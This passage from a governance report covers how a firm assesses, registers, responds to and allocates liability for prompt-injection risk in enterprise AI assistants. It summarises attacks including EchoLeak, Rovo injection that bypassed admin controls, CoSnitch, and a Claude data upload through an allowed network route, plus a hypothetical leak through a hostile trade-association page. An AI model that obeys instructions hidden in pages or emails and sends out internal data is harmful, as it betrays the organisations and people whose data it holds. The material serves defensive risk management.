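3. If the assessment finds a serious problem, the firm changes the settings first. Clinton advises looking for the conditions under which the organisation would approve a use, instead of aiming for a yes or no.
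4. The head of IT estimates how often an attack might succeed and describes the worst credible damage. The compliance manager, who did not set up the technical controls, checks the draft.
5. The managing director accepts the risk, asks for further controls or refuses the use. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may be a bad use for a language model.
6. The firm records the decision, its conditions, its expiry date and the events that would require an earlier review.

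Anthropic's governance teams use agents to read vendors' questionnaires and flag changes in subprocessors, but Clinton reserves the decision to accept the risk for people with the authority to make it.

#### Clinton's four questions

For the second step, Clinton's guide lists four questions that Anthropic asks about every proposed agent: what untrusted content it takes in, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage would result if it went wrong, and how much the organisation can see. Clinton estimates damage by multiplying scope by severity, so a mistake in one file counts for less than the same mistake across a company.

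The table compares Anthropic's answers for its incident-response agent, which helps engineers during technical emergencies, with the firm's answers for its general staff.

| Question | Anthropic's agent | The firm's general staff |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | None, only internal logs and Slack messages | Web pages, outside emails and shared documents |
| Actions, and on whose behalf | Reads logs, posts in Slack and creates documents, under its own account | Searches, fetches approved pages, reads internal files and email, and drafts email, as the employee |
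| Extent of damage | Mildly sensitive log lines in a restricted channel | Bad advice, or internal text in an approved site's logs |
| Visibility | Every action reaches the security team's monitoring system | Queries and tool calls, but not the decisions of the provider's filters |

To judge the possible damage, David C suggests imagining that an attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. This is a harsher test than asking what the assistant is likely to do. The firm's general staff include the human resources team, whose accounts can open medical and disciplinary records, so the head of IT blocks the assistant from those folders before going any further.

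The customer also needs to check the answer to the visibility question for each product. As of July, Anthropic's formal audit logs did not include activity in Claude Cowork, so a firm that assumed the logs were complete would have recorded a wrong answer. A customer could stream the activity to its own monitoring system, but only if an administrator set this up.

#### When a correct answer goes out of date

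After an upgrade that changed only its model, this agent asked a second agent in Slack to write a fix. The written answer about what the agent could do was still accurate, because it could already post in Slack before the upgrade and did nothing else. The written answer about what damage it could cause was no longer accurate, because the worst outcome had been log lines in a restricted channel and was now a proposed code change containing a log line. A person still had to review the change, and Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened from its logs, so Clinton reasonably concludes that the controls worked.

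This is one case, from a company with unusually capable agents, so it can't show how often upgrades have such effects. But a firm that reviewed its risks only when someone changed a setting would have had no reason to review them after the upgrade.

### Estimating successful attacks per year

For the fourth step, the firm multiplies six numbers:

Expected successes = staff × web answers per day × working days × pages per answer × share of hostile pages × attack success rate

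To allow for growing use, the head of IT assumes that each of the 400 general staff gets 10 web answers a day, twice the number of searches planned for the pilot. With 220 working days a year and 5 pages per answer, the assistant reads 4.4 million pages a year. If one page in a million is hostile, it reads 4.4 hostile pages a year. If 1% of attacks succeed, the firm should expect 0.044 successful attacks a year, or about one every 23 years. With ten times as many hostile pages, it should expect 0.44 a year, or roughly one every two years.

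Every input except the number of staff and working days is an assumption. Doubling any of them doubles the result, so the one the firm knows least about matters most. In the next table, the head of IT gives each uncertain input a plausible range and leaves the others at their original values.

| Assumption | Value used | Range considered | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web answers per person per day | 10 | 5 to 20 | 0.022 to 0.088 |
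| Pages per answer | 5 | 2 to 20 | 0.018 to 0.18 |
| Attack success rate | 1% | 0.1% to 4% | 0.0044 to 0.18 |
| Share of hostile pages | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0044 to 4.4 |

The share of hostile pages matters by far the most. Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions at roughly one web address in 100,000, but many of those were harmless, so the figure of one in a million is based on about a tenth being hostile. If all were hostile, the firm would get the higher estimate of 0.44. The top of the range allows for attackers who put their instructions on pages that firms like this one are likely to visit.

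Even that range may be too narrow. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, which found that its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the prompts it observed. If 1% of the general staff's 880,000 yearly answers involved an injection, and 1% of those attacks worked, the firm would suffer 88 successful attacks a year. Check Point's figure is a poor guide to this firm's web searches, because a detection need not be a real attack and the traffic Check Point monitors may differ considerably from the firm's. Still, the gap between 0.044 and 88 is a good reason not to treat either number as a forecast.

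The success rate is uncertain too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports average success rates of about 3% to 4% for indirect attacks on the GPT-5.6 models, and warns that these are not probabilities of a breach in real use. The 1% used here is a round number between those results and the lower rates of newer models.

The firm can replace some of the assumptions with measurements. It should be able to count from its own logs how many answers staff get and how many pages the assistant reads. It needs the provider's help to estimate the share of hostile pages, because the provider sees traffic from many customers and could report how many injections its filters flag per million pages. That figure would improve the estimate more than a more precise attack success rate would.

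#### What the estimate leaves out

The expected number of successful attacks doesn't measure harm. Under the same assumptions, the 160 staff who work with client files would face only 0.0176 successful attacks a year, because there are fewer of them. But their risk is worse, because one successful attack in a session with client files could expose a client's contract.

Successes tend to come in clusters, so a yearly average of 0.044 can also mean many incidents in one year and none in most others.

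Finally, the estimate covers only web pages. A stranger can email an employee directly instead of waiting for the assistant to find a page, so email needs its own estimate and register entry.

### The firm's register entry

The head of IT drafts this entry for the managing director:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Use | Web search for 400 general staff, with live pages from approved sites only |
| Risk | A hidden instruction causes a misleading answer, or puts internal text in a request to an approved site |
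| Worst credible damage | A confidential internal document reaches an outsider, or a client acts on false advice |
| Estimate | 0.044 successes a year, or 0.44 with ten times as many hostile pages; both rest on assumptions |
| Main unknown | The share of hostile pages among those the assistant reads |
| Missing from the provider's disclosure | An attack rate for search combined with email and internal documents |
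| Conditions | No sending, sharing or editing; no access to client files or human resources folders; memory off; weekly log review |
| Prepared by | Head of IT |
| Checked by | Compliance manager |
| Accepted by | Managing director, on 1 March 2027 |
| Expires | 31 August 2027, or earlier if a review finds that the entry is no longer accurate |

The managing director could reasonably sign this. Even the higher estimate is less than one successful attack a year, and the conditions limit what an attacker could gain. If the hostile share turned out to be one in 10,000, the firm would expect about four a year and should probably restrict search to approved sites.

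By signing, the managing director accepts only the risk described in the entry. If an administrator later gives a general employee access to client files, the signature does not cover that risk. The head of IT is accountable for keeping the conditions in place, and the provider is accountable for the accuracy of its disclosure.

The acceptance lasts six months because models and attacks change too quickly for an annual review. If nobody renews it by 31 August, the head of IT turns off web search for the group. Otherwise, nobody would have much reason to do the review on time.

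### Events that require an earlier review

The firm shouldn't wait for August if something makes the entry wrong before then. Four kinds of events can do this.

| Event | What may no longer be true | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The attack success rate, and what the assistant does with its existing tools | Repeats the acceptance tests, reads the new rates and answers the four questions again |
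| New connector, or a new action in an existing one | The answers about untrusted content, actions and damage | Keeps it off until the managing director has accepted a revised entry |
| New group | The data within reach and the number of pages read | Writes a separate entry for that group |
| New incident, at the firm or at another customer of the provider | The estimate, and perhaps the belief that a control works | Turns off the affected feature if necessary and reviews the entry within a week |

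The provider should tell all customers about new kinds of successful attack, including those customers that were not affected. This firm may go years without an attack of its own, so reports of attacks on other customers are important.

The first event will happen most often. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026), Fable 5.1 in September, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). A customer that always used the newest Fable model would have had two upgrades in five months. Clinton warns that a register reviewed quarterly can't keep up with systems that change faster than that, and recommends automating part of the work.

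For a firm of 600, a short check after a model change is enough. Within ten working days, the head of IT repeats the acceptance tests and notes any changed answers. If nothing important has changed, the head of IT adds a dated line to the register, and the original expiry date still applies. If the damage could be greater than before, or the provider has published no injection results for the new model, the entry goes back to the managing director. In the meantime, the 400 staff keep their access, but the firm doesn't extend search to anyone else.

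The firm can run the short check only if it knows that the model has changed. It should ask the provider to announce changes in advance, including changes to fallback models, and to record in the logs which model produced each answer.

### Does disclosure shift the risk unfairly?

Critics can object that by disclosing a risk, a provider passes it to a customer who can't assess it. The Decoder made a similar complaint when OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams. People can learn to recognise scams, but only OpenAI can fix its agent, so in The Decoder's view the comparison shifts responsibility onto users or suggests it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams.

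The complaint is convincing when applied to individual employees, who can't see white text on a white page or judge a model's training. The firm is better placed, but it still can't inspect the provider's filters or see attacks on other customers. A provider that gives a warning without a rate is asking the firm to accept a risk of unknown size.

The usual reply is that only the customer knows the value of its data. OpenAI can't tell whether a folder contains lunch menus or the terms of an unannounced merger. If it set a single level of caution for everyone, a bakery would lose useful features and a law firm might still have too little protection. Customers may also have duties that no provider can take over. According to Constantin, Deliverance AI argues that banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail. A bank carries that risk whether or not the provider discloses it, but disclosure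 at least lets the bank prepare.

This reply is right about damage but doesn't address the complaint about likelihood. The customer knows how much damage a leak would do, but the provider knows much more about how often one might happen. In a fair division, the provider should therefore disclose the likelihood as well as it can, and the customer should judge the damage and decide whether to accept the risk. A provider that gives an "Elevated Risk" label without a rate has done only part of its job. Excluding the feature from the standard warranties not only informs the customer but can also limit OpenAI's liability, to an extent that depends on the contract and the law.

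A small customer may be unable to get better figures, but it can still make a sound decision by assuming that an attack will succeed and allowing only uses where it could bear the consequences. The firm could probably bear the loss of an ordinary internal memo, but it should not assume the same about a client's merger plans. It should therefore keep the research and file sessions separate until it has evidence to support a less cautious choice.

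The firm's clients could make the same complaint about the firm. They know the value of their documents, but they can't see which assistant reads those documents or what the managing director has signed. If the firm ever lets an assistant read client files and the open web together, it should tell those clients what could go wrong, how likely it thinks that is and what it has done about it, and let them refuse.

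## Responding to incidents and settling liability

Six weeks after the managing director signs the register entry, an intruder alters a page on a trade association's website, which is on the firm's approved list. One of the 400 general staff then asks the assistant about new industry rules. The assistant reads the page, follows an instruction hidden in it, and puts three lines of an internal staffing memo into the address of its next request to the site, where the intruder can read them in the logs.

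In the first hours, the firm and the provider have to stop the leak and find out what information got out. Later, the people named in the memo may want compensation, and they never agreed to the firm's responsibility matrix.

### The order of response

The firm can't complete any of the six steps well without something from the provider.

| Step | Who can act | What the other side must hand over |
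|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff who notice odd answers; the provider, which sees attacks on many customers | Firm: the question, answer, time and sources. Provider: warnings about attacks elsewhere |
| Contain | Head of IT, by switching features off; the provider, by blocking the attack for everyone | Provider: which switches also stop open sessions |
| Preserve logs | Each side, for the records it holds | Provider: queries, requested addresses, tool calls, filter decisions and model version |
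| Notify | Firm, to clients, staff and regulators; the provider, for data it controls | Provider: whose data left, when and where it went |
| Fix | Provider, for the model and filters; firm, for its permissions and approved list | Provider: what it changed and how it tested the change. Firm: the results of its own retest |
| Compensate | Firm, to the people harmed; provider, to the firm if the contract requires it | The records behind each side's account |

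Detection here depends partly on luck. The employee reports the answer at 11:05 because it ends strangely. If it had looked normal, the request might have stayed in the log until the weekly review. The provider may see more of the problem, because the same page could be misleading assistants at other companies. CoSAI makes platform providers responsible for notifying customers of incidents on their platforms and for defining service levels that limit how long their part of the response takes. The firm should check that its contract contains both.

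At 11:15, the head of IT turns off access to live web pages for all 400 people, without waiting to learn exactly what happened. Cached search still works, so a false alarm would cause little disruption. IT also closes the open sessions, because some changes to settings apply only to new sessions.

Switching off a feature normally leaves the records intact, but deleting a saved memory or resetting an account may erase them. IT therefore copies the conversation, the saved memories and the malicious page before cleaning anything up, and asks the provider to suspend scheduled deletion. Only the provider can say what its filters did with the page.

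If the memo contains personal data, European data protection law requires the firm to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The 72 hours include weekends. If the head of IT confirms the leak at noon on Tuesday, the firm has until noon on Friday, though it can send an incomplete notice and add details later. A provider that acts as a processor must tell the firm about a breach "without undue delay". That is too vague to plan around, so the contract should set a limit of 24 hours. A support desk that replies in five working days would be too late.

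Duties may differ when data leaks through a search query, because Microsoft is the controller of Copilot's queries and has its own duty to assess a breach of that data. The firm should ask whether Microsoft has done so, and still decide for itself whom it needs to tell.

The provider then changes whatever let the instruction through, and the firm removes the site from its approved list. The firm repeats its acceptance tests before turning live pages back on, and the managing director reviews the register entry.

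### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak, their name for a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Before Copilot answers a question, it retrieves relevant text from the user's email and documents. An outsider could send the user an email that Copilot would later retrieve, and instructions in that email could make Copilot disclose other data from its context. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack did not require the user to do anything in particular, so the researchers called it "zero-click".

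TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the researchers' main objection, that an email from someone without privileges should not be able to reach privileged data. The outsider had no permission to read the employee's files and used Copilot's permission instead.

Microsoft finished its fix in May, about four months after the report, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said that customers did not need to do anything because it had fixed the flaw on its own systems. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft also said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

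Under the firm's matrix, the provider is responsible for making the assistant resist instructions in web pages and emails, and this is the duty that failed. A customer could have reduced the damage by limiting what Copilot could read. But Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that the exposure came with the default configuration, so customers could be vulnerable without making a mistake.

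Four months is a long time for a flaw that could expose a company's email. Microsoft had good reason to keep the details private until it had a fix, because publishing them would have helped attackers. A customer can still prepare for an undisclosed flaw by describing the failure in general terms in its register. An entry for "a hidden instruction in an outside email exposes internal data" would have covered EchoLeak before anyone discovered it.

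### A Rovo setting that did not hold

The security company PromptArmor found a different kind of failure in Atlassian's assistant, Rovo. Administrators can control Rovo's web search for a whole organisation, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an indirect injection that sent data out despite those controls, again without a click. The researchers played the attacker, and their logs contained work tickets from Jira and documents from Confluence.

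The head of IT, who is accountable in the firm's matrix for deciding which tools are on, may not be to blame. An administrator who had restricted web search would have made the right decision and still lost the data, because Atlassian's switch did not stop this attack. The same row of the matrix requires the provider to supply switches that work. The administrator could have discovered the problem only by attacking the company's own assistant, which most customers cannot do.

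The head of IT would need evidence to make this argument. A dated record of the setting and the test that followed it shows that the firm had done its part before the leak.

*Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, August 2026) reported another Rovo flaw that let one crafted link make the assistant send out company data. Atlassian fixed it. Training staff to be careful with links might have prevented some attacks of this kind, but a link that opens the company's own assistant is hard to recognise as dangerous, so the provider was in a much better position to prevent them.

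### Three more Copilot disclosures in 2026

*Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, June 2026) reports that researchers had found a flaw, similar to EchoLeak, that exposed company files and authentication codes. The codes are particularly valuable to an attacker, who may be able to use one to sign in to another system.

In August, the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that let attackers use malicious links and false memories to get past Copilot's safeguards. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that Microsoft patched the flaws on its servers. On 5 December, *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported three similar methods of stealing data, together called ReLeak.

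A Copilot customer that reviewed its register entry after each public report would therefore have done three reviews in less than six months. The reports show that the provider usually has to make the repair. The customer's most useful work comes earlier, when it decides what the assistant can read and where it can send data. The reports don't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, because researchers have more reason to examine a widely used product.

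### When a vendor rejects the report

A provider may also deny that anything needs repair. In October 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger told Anthropic that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude's network settings did not block the upload because they allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers.

Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as out of scope, saying that it concerned model safety and was not a security vulnerability. Within a week, Anthropic reversed this decision, confirmed that such reports were in scope and attributed the closure to a process error.

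The first answer had some logic, because prompt injection isn't a coding mistake that a programmer can simply correct, and Anthropic had warned users that this feature could put their data at risk. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, the security team might receive thousands of reports that it couldn't close.

That logic works for individual failures of the model but not for this one. The route out of the sandbox was a design choice that Anthropic could change without making the model more resistant. And a customer whose data has gone to a stranger has the same duties to its clients no matter which team at Anthropic handles the report.

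The firm's contract should therefore define an incident by its effect, such as customer data reaching someone the customer did not authorise. The provider would then have to preserve logs and answer questions even if it thinks the user made a mistake. This definition also helps when a provider points out that an employee approved the action, since the approval prompt may not have shown what the assistant was about to send.

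### Courts and company chatbots

The firm and its provider can agree on who does what, but their agreement doesn't bind a client, an employee or a stranger whom the assistant harms. So far, courts have addressed false statements more than leaked data.

The best-known early case began in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot told a customer they could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind courts, although CoSAI describes this one as a court ruling.

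The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A consumer organisation had sued Aesthetify, a beauty treatment company whose website chatbot falsely described its two doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court refused to treat the chatbot as a third party, regardless of the data used to train or ground it. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) records that the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, so the ruling is not final.

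Both cases involved a chatbot that a company had offered to the public. The 600-person firm uses its assistant internally, so neither ruling applies directly when an employee reads a wrong answer. If the employee sent that answer to a client under the firm's name, the firm would have even less chance of blaming the software, because a person chose to send it.

### Google and the Munich ruling

One case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with a German word for "scam", the overview began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher and a subsidiary with other companies. The first article it cited mentioned neither the publisher nor the subsidiary.

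On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims (LG München I, 2026). Search engines in Germany are usually liable for other people's content only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court refused Google this protection because the overview organised the material in new wording and included claims found in none of the linked pages. The court also reasoned that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and that Google could have compared the overview with its sources.

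The court also worried about a gap in protection. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over statements those sites had never made, so if Google had been liable only for obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to hold responsible for a less obvious one. The same gap could appear when an enterprise assistant combines several harmless pages into a damaging falsehood.

Google's handling of the complaint shows how slowly a provider can respond to a notification. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers' lawyer emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. A firm with a 72-hour deadline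 could not wait 22 days for a provider's first question about the substance of a complaint.

#### Did the court reject Google's AI warning?

Boyd (2026) writes in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* that Google unsuccessfully relied on a notice telling users that AI can make mistakes. The judgment supports a narrower conclusion. It records Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally release whoever made it from liability.

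But the court also found that the overview didn't indicate that its content might be unreliable. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* points out that the judgment doesn't make clear whether Google's notice appeared at the time. TCI Law describes the notice as small, grey and placed at the end of the overview. It doubts that this would be enough and suggests a prominent warning at the top instead.

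The ruling therefore leaves open whether a clear warning could protect a provider, but it gives the firm good reason not to rely on a disclaimer at the bottom of a client report that AI may have made mistakes. The court added that Google's feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link, and a client could say the same of advice it has paid for.

#### An injunction that may not last

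The publishers won an interim injunction, an order to stop backed by a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. They did not win damages, and the order did not require proof that Google was at fault. A firm seeking compensation for a lost contract would have to bring a different claim.

The injunction is also provisional. Google told The Decoder that it was reviewing the decision, which was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). So reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal (*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, 2026).

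Other courts may treat AI summaries differently. On 1 June, a regional court in Berlin ruled for Google after a perfume maker complained that an AI overview had recommended cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the two rulings are compatible, because the Berlin overview stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. The Berlin case also concerned trademarks. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees more conflict between the rulings and prefers the Berlin court's approach, because treating every generated answer as the provider's own could encourage excessive moderation.

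SKW Schwarz explains the results better, although the courts' general descriptions of AI search differ. For an enterprise assistant, the Berlin ruling makes accurate citations more valuable. An answer that stays close to its sources may be easier to defend as a summary than one that invents a connection, which looks like a new statement by whoever supplied the answer.

In July 2026, a US court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case can continue, but the ruling does not decide who is liable.

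### What the statutes add

The EU's AI Act defines two roles that resemble provider and customer. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its authority in a professional activity. When the firm buys a finished assistant, it is a deployer. If it builds its own assistant on a model from OpenAI and launches it under its own name, it becomes the provider of that assistant, while OpenAI remains the provider of the model.

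The Act treats some uses as high-risk, including certain systems for selecting job applicants. If the human resources team starts using a general assistant to rank candidates, the firm may take on a provider's duties for that use, even without writing any code, because it has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one. The usage policy should therefore ban high-risk uses that the firm has not assessed, and the compliance manager should add this ban.

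These roles determine who has to meet regulatory duties, but they don't settle who pays an injured person. The Munich court called Google a provider under the Act, but found that the Act gave the publishers only a right to complain to a regulator. It based its order on German civil law.

The revised EU Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim compensation from the manufacturer if a defect causes them harm, such as injury, damaged property or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. They don't have to prove negligence, and a contract can't remove their right to claim. Only individuals can claim, so a client company whose merger plans leak would have to rely on other law.

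Data protection law may be more useful to the employees named in the staffing memo. If a controller and a processor are both responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to the injured person for all of it. Whoever pays can then recover the other's share. The employees therefore don't need the matrix to decide whom to sue. If the firm pays them, it can use the matrix and the logs to show which part of the failure the provider was responsible for.

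Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The deploying organisation should remain accountable for its agents and allocate duties among its staff and outside suppliers. An injured client couldn't sue under the framework because it is voluntary, but a firm could use it to check its matrix.

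### Is the deploying organisation always responsible?

The rulings and rules only partly support what vendors and consultants often tell customers, that the law makes the deploying organisation responsible for its AI.

| Source | Who answers to the injured person or regulator |
|---|---|
| Air Canada and Hamm | The company that put the chatbot on its website |
| Munich | Google, which supplied and ran the AI |
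| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties to regulators |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer |
| EU data protection law | Controller, processor or both |
| California's AB 316 | Any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI |
| Singapore's framework | The deploying organisation, on a voluntary basis |

The claim is strongest when a company uses AI to speak to its own customers. DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving towards strict liability for what the AI says, although it acknowledges that neither chatbot case came from a high-level court.

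The Munich ruling seems to point the other way, but Google both made the system and showed its answers to the public, so the court did not have to choose between a provider and a deployer. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German rulings converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its generative system tells the public. That principle would cover the firm if it put an assistant on its website, but it doesn't settle who is liable when Copilot gives an employee a false summary and the employee sends it to a client.

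California's AB 316 offers a more useful model for a dispute between the firm and its provider. According to DLA Piper, the law bars defendants from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If a client sued both companies, neither could argue that the assistant acted on its own, but each could try to show that the other had contributed more to the harm. The test records from the head of IT would help the firm. A signed register entry could help the firm by showing that it had considered the risk, or hurt it by showing that it had foreseen the risk.

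A customer should expect its clients to turn to it first, since they have a contract with it and may not know which assistant it uses. But the customer should not necessarily bear the whole loss.

### Caps, exclusions and indemnities

The contract largely determines whether the firm can recover its loss from the provider. A cap limits the total the provider must pay. An exclusion removes liability for some kinds of loss, often including lost profits. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims by outsiders.

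Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer business customers indemnities against copyright claims over their models' output, subject to conditions. These help if the assistant reproduces someone's article, but not if a client's contract goes to a stranger. A buyer that sees "indemnity" in a sales presentation should ask which claims it covers.

Exclusions can also apply to individual features, such as those OpenAI labels "Elevated Risk", so providers may promise the least for the features most exposed to injection. The new liability limit in Microsoft's Copilot Studio terms helps a customer only if it is high enough to matter.

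Software contracts often cap liability at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the firm pays $30 a month for each of its 600 users, its yearly fees are $216,000. Suppose the assistant leaks a client's merger plans and the firm has to pay the client $2 million. Even if the provider is entirely at fault, the firm must cover $1,784,000 itself, unless an exception applies or the law overrides the cap.

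The firm can ask for a higher liability cap for breaches of confidentiality and data protection, though with 600 people it may not be large enough to get one. It can still ask the provider to preserve evidence and cooperate after an incident, which costs the provider much less. It should also check whether its own insurance excludes losses caused by AI.

If the firm can't close the gap, the head of IT should record the $1,784,000 it could owe in the register entry for any use that involves client files. A managing director who would accept a risk described only as "a small chance of a data leak" may decide differently after seeing the amount.
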